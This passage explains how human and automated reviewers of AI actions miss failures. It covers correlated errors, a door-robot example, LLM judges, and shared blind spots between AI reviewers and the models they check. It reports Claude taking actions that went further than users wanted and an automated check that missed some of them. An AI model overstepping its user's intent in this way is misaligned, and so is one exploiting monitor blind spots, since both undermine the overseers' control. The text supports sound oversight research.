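If two reviewers miss failures independently and each catches 70 percent, together they would catch 91 percent, but if each catches 13.6 percent, together they would catch only about 25 percent. The gain is often smaller in practice because the same failures are hard for everyone. Chen and Howe cite earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as inconclusive because a later study found a benefit.

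Anthropic's experiment shows the same overlap between people's mistakes and those of its automated check. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's.

This overlap can also mislead a company estimating how many failures escaped both reviewers. A common method estimates the total number of failures by multiplying the two reviewers' counts and dividing by the number that both caught. Here that gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands, which implies that 35 escaped both reviewers, but 110 actually did.

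### When supervisors have different standards

Two reviewers can also disagree because they want different things. Basich and colleagues studied two safety drivers who tended to override their car in different situations, and concluded from this that no single model of feedback fits everyone. The analysis was preliminary and covered only two drivers, so some of the difference could come from the trips each driver made.

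The correction formula doesn't help with such differences, because it assumes that each opening is either good or bad regardless of who judges it. Suppose one of the door robot's supervisors objects to scuffs and would reject 12 percent of its openings, while the other would reject 4 percent. If each judges half the openings, the robot's pooled estimate of its approval rate is 0.92, which is above the threshold of 0.90, so it may act alone. On the stricter supervisor's shifts, though, its true approval rate is 0.88.

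The company could keep a separate estimate for each supervisor, but each estimate would use half as many labels. It could also agree on a written standard in advance, as Basich and colleagues suggest. Specifying in the standard whether scuffs count would remove this disagreement without additional reviews.

Random inconsistency does less harm than a failure that people consistently overlook. In simulated driving, Basich and colleagues found that a supervisor who was 80 percent consistent had to give about twice as many signals as a more consistent one, but the car still learned the best level of autonomy in every situation it could reach. Extra signals average out random mistakes but don't correct for a supervisor who approves nearly everything.

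### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired and can examine every action instead of a sample, but it still makes mistakes. In March 2026, Anthropic tested an earlier version of its check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The check missed 17 percent of them and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

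How many errors an automated reviewer catches also depends on how much of the source it can check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial summaries, some of which contained one planted error. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the original accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine.

Sometimes a company fails to use what the automated reviewer finds. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automated checks on a food-ordering agent with a full human review of its test conversations. In one batch, the checks caught two of nine recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, they flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. The AI judge had often described such defects in its notes, but the pass-or-fail result depended only on whether the agent crashed, stopped responding or broke a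 fixed rule. This was one company's setup, and using the judge's notes to decide the result could fix much of the problem. As long as the checks flag nothing, however, Se is 0, Sp is 1 and the correction formula gives 0/0.

An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI system it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Using a reviewer from another developer only partly helps. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), mixing model families made errors less correlated but did not remove the models' shared blind spot.

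Companies therefore need people to check a sample of the automated reviewer's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, then applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to all its verdicts. This takes many labels when failures are rare. The door robot's owner needs around 60 bad openings to measure a sensitivity of about 80 percent to within 10 percentage points. Finding that many at a failure rate of 4 percent takes about 1,500 random audits, or 300 days at five a day. Inserting failures deliberately would be faster, but would cover only the kinds of damage the owner thought to include.

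The people who check this sample have to be more reliable than a typical user clicking through prompts. If Anthropic had treated its testers' answers as the truth, its check would have appeared to block 96 percent of dangerous commands (137 of the 143 that testers refused) and 88 percent of safe ones (800 of the 910 that testers approved). An engineer who trusted those answers would have loosened the check even though it was right.
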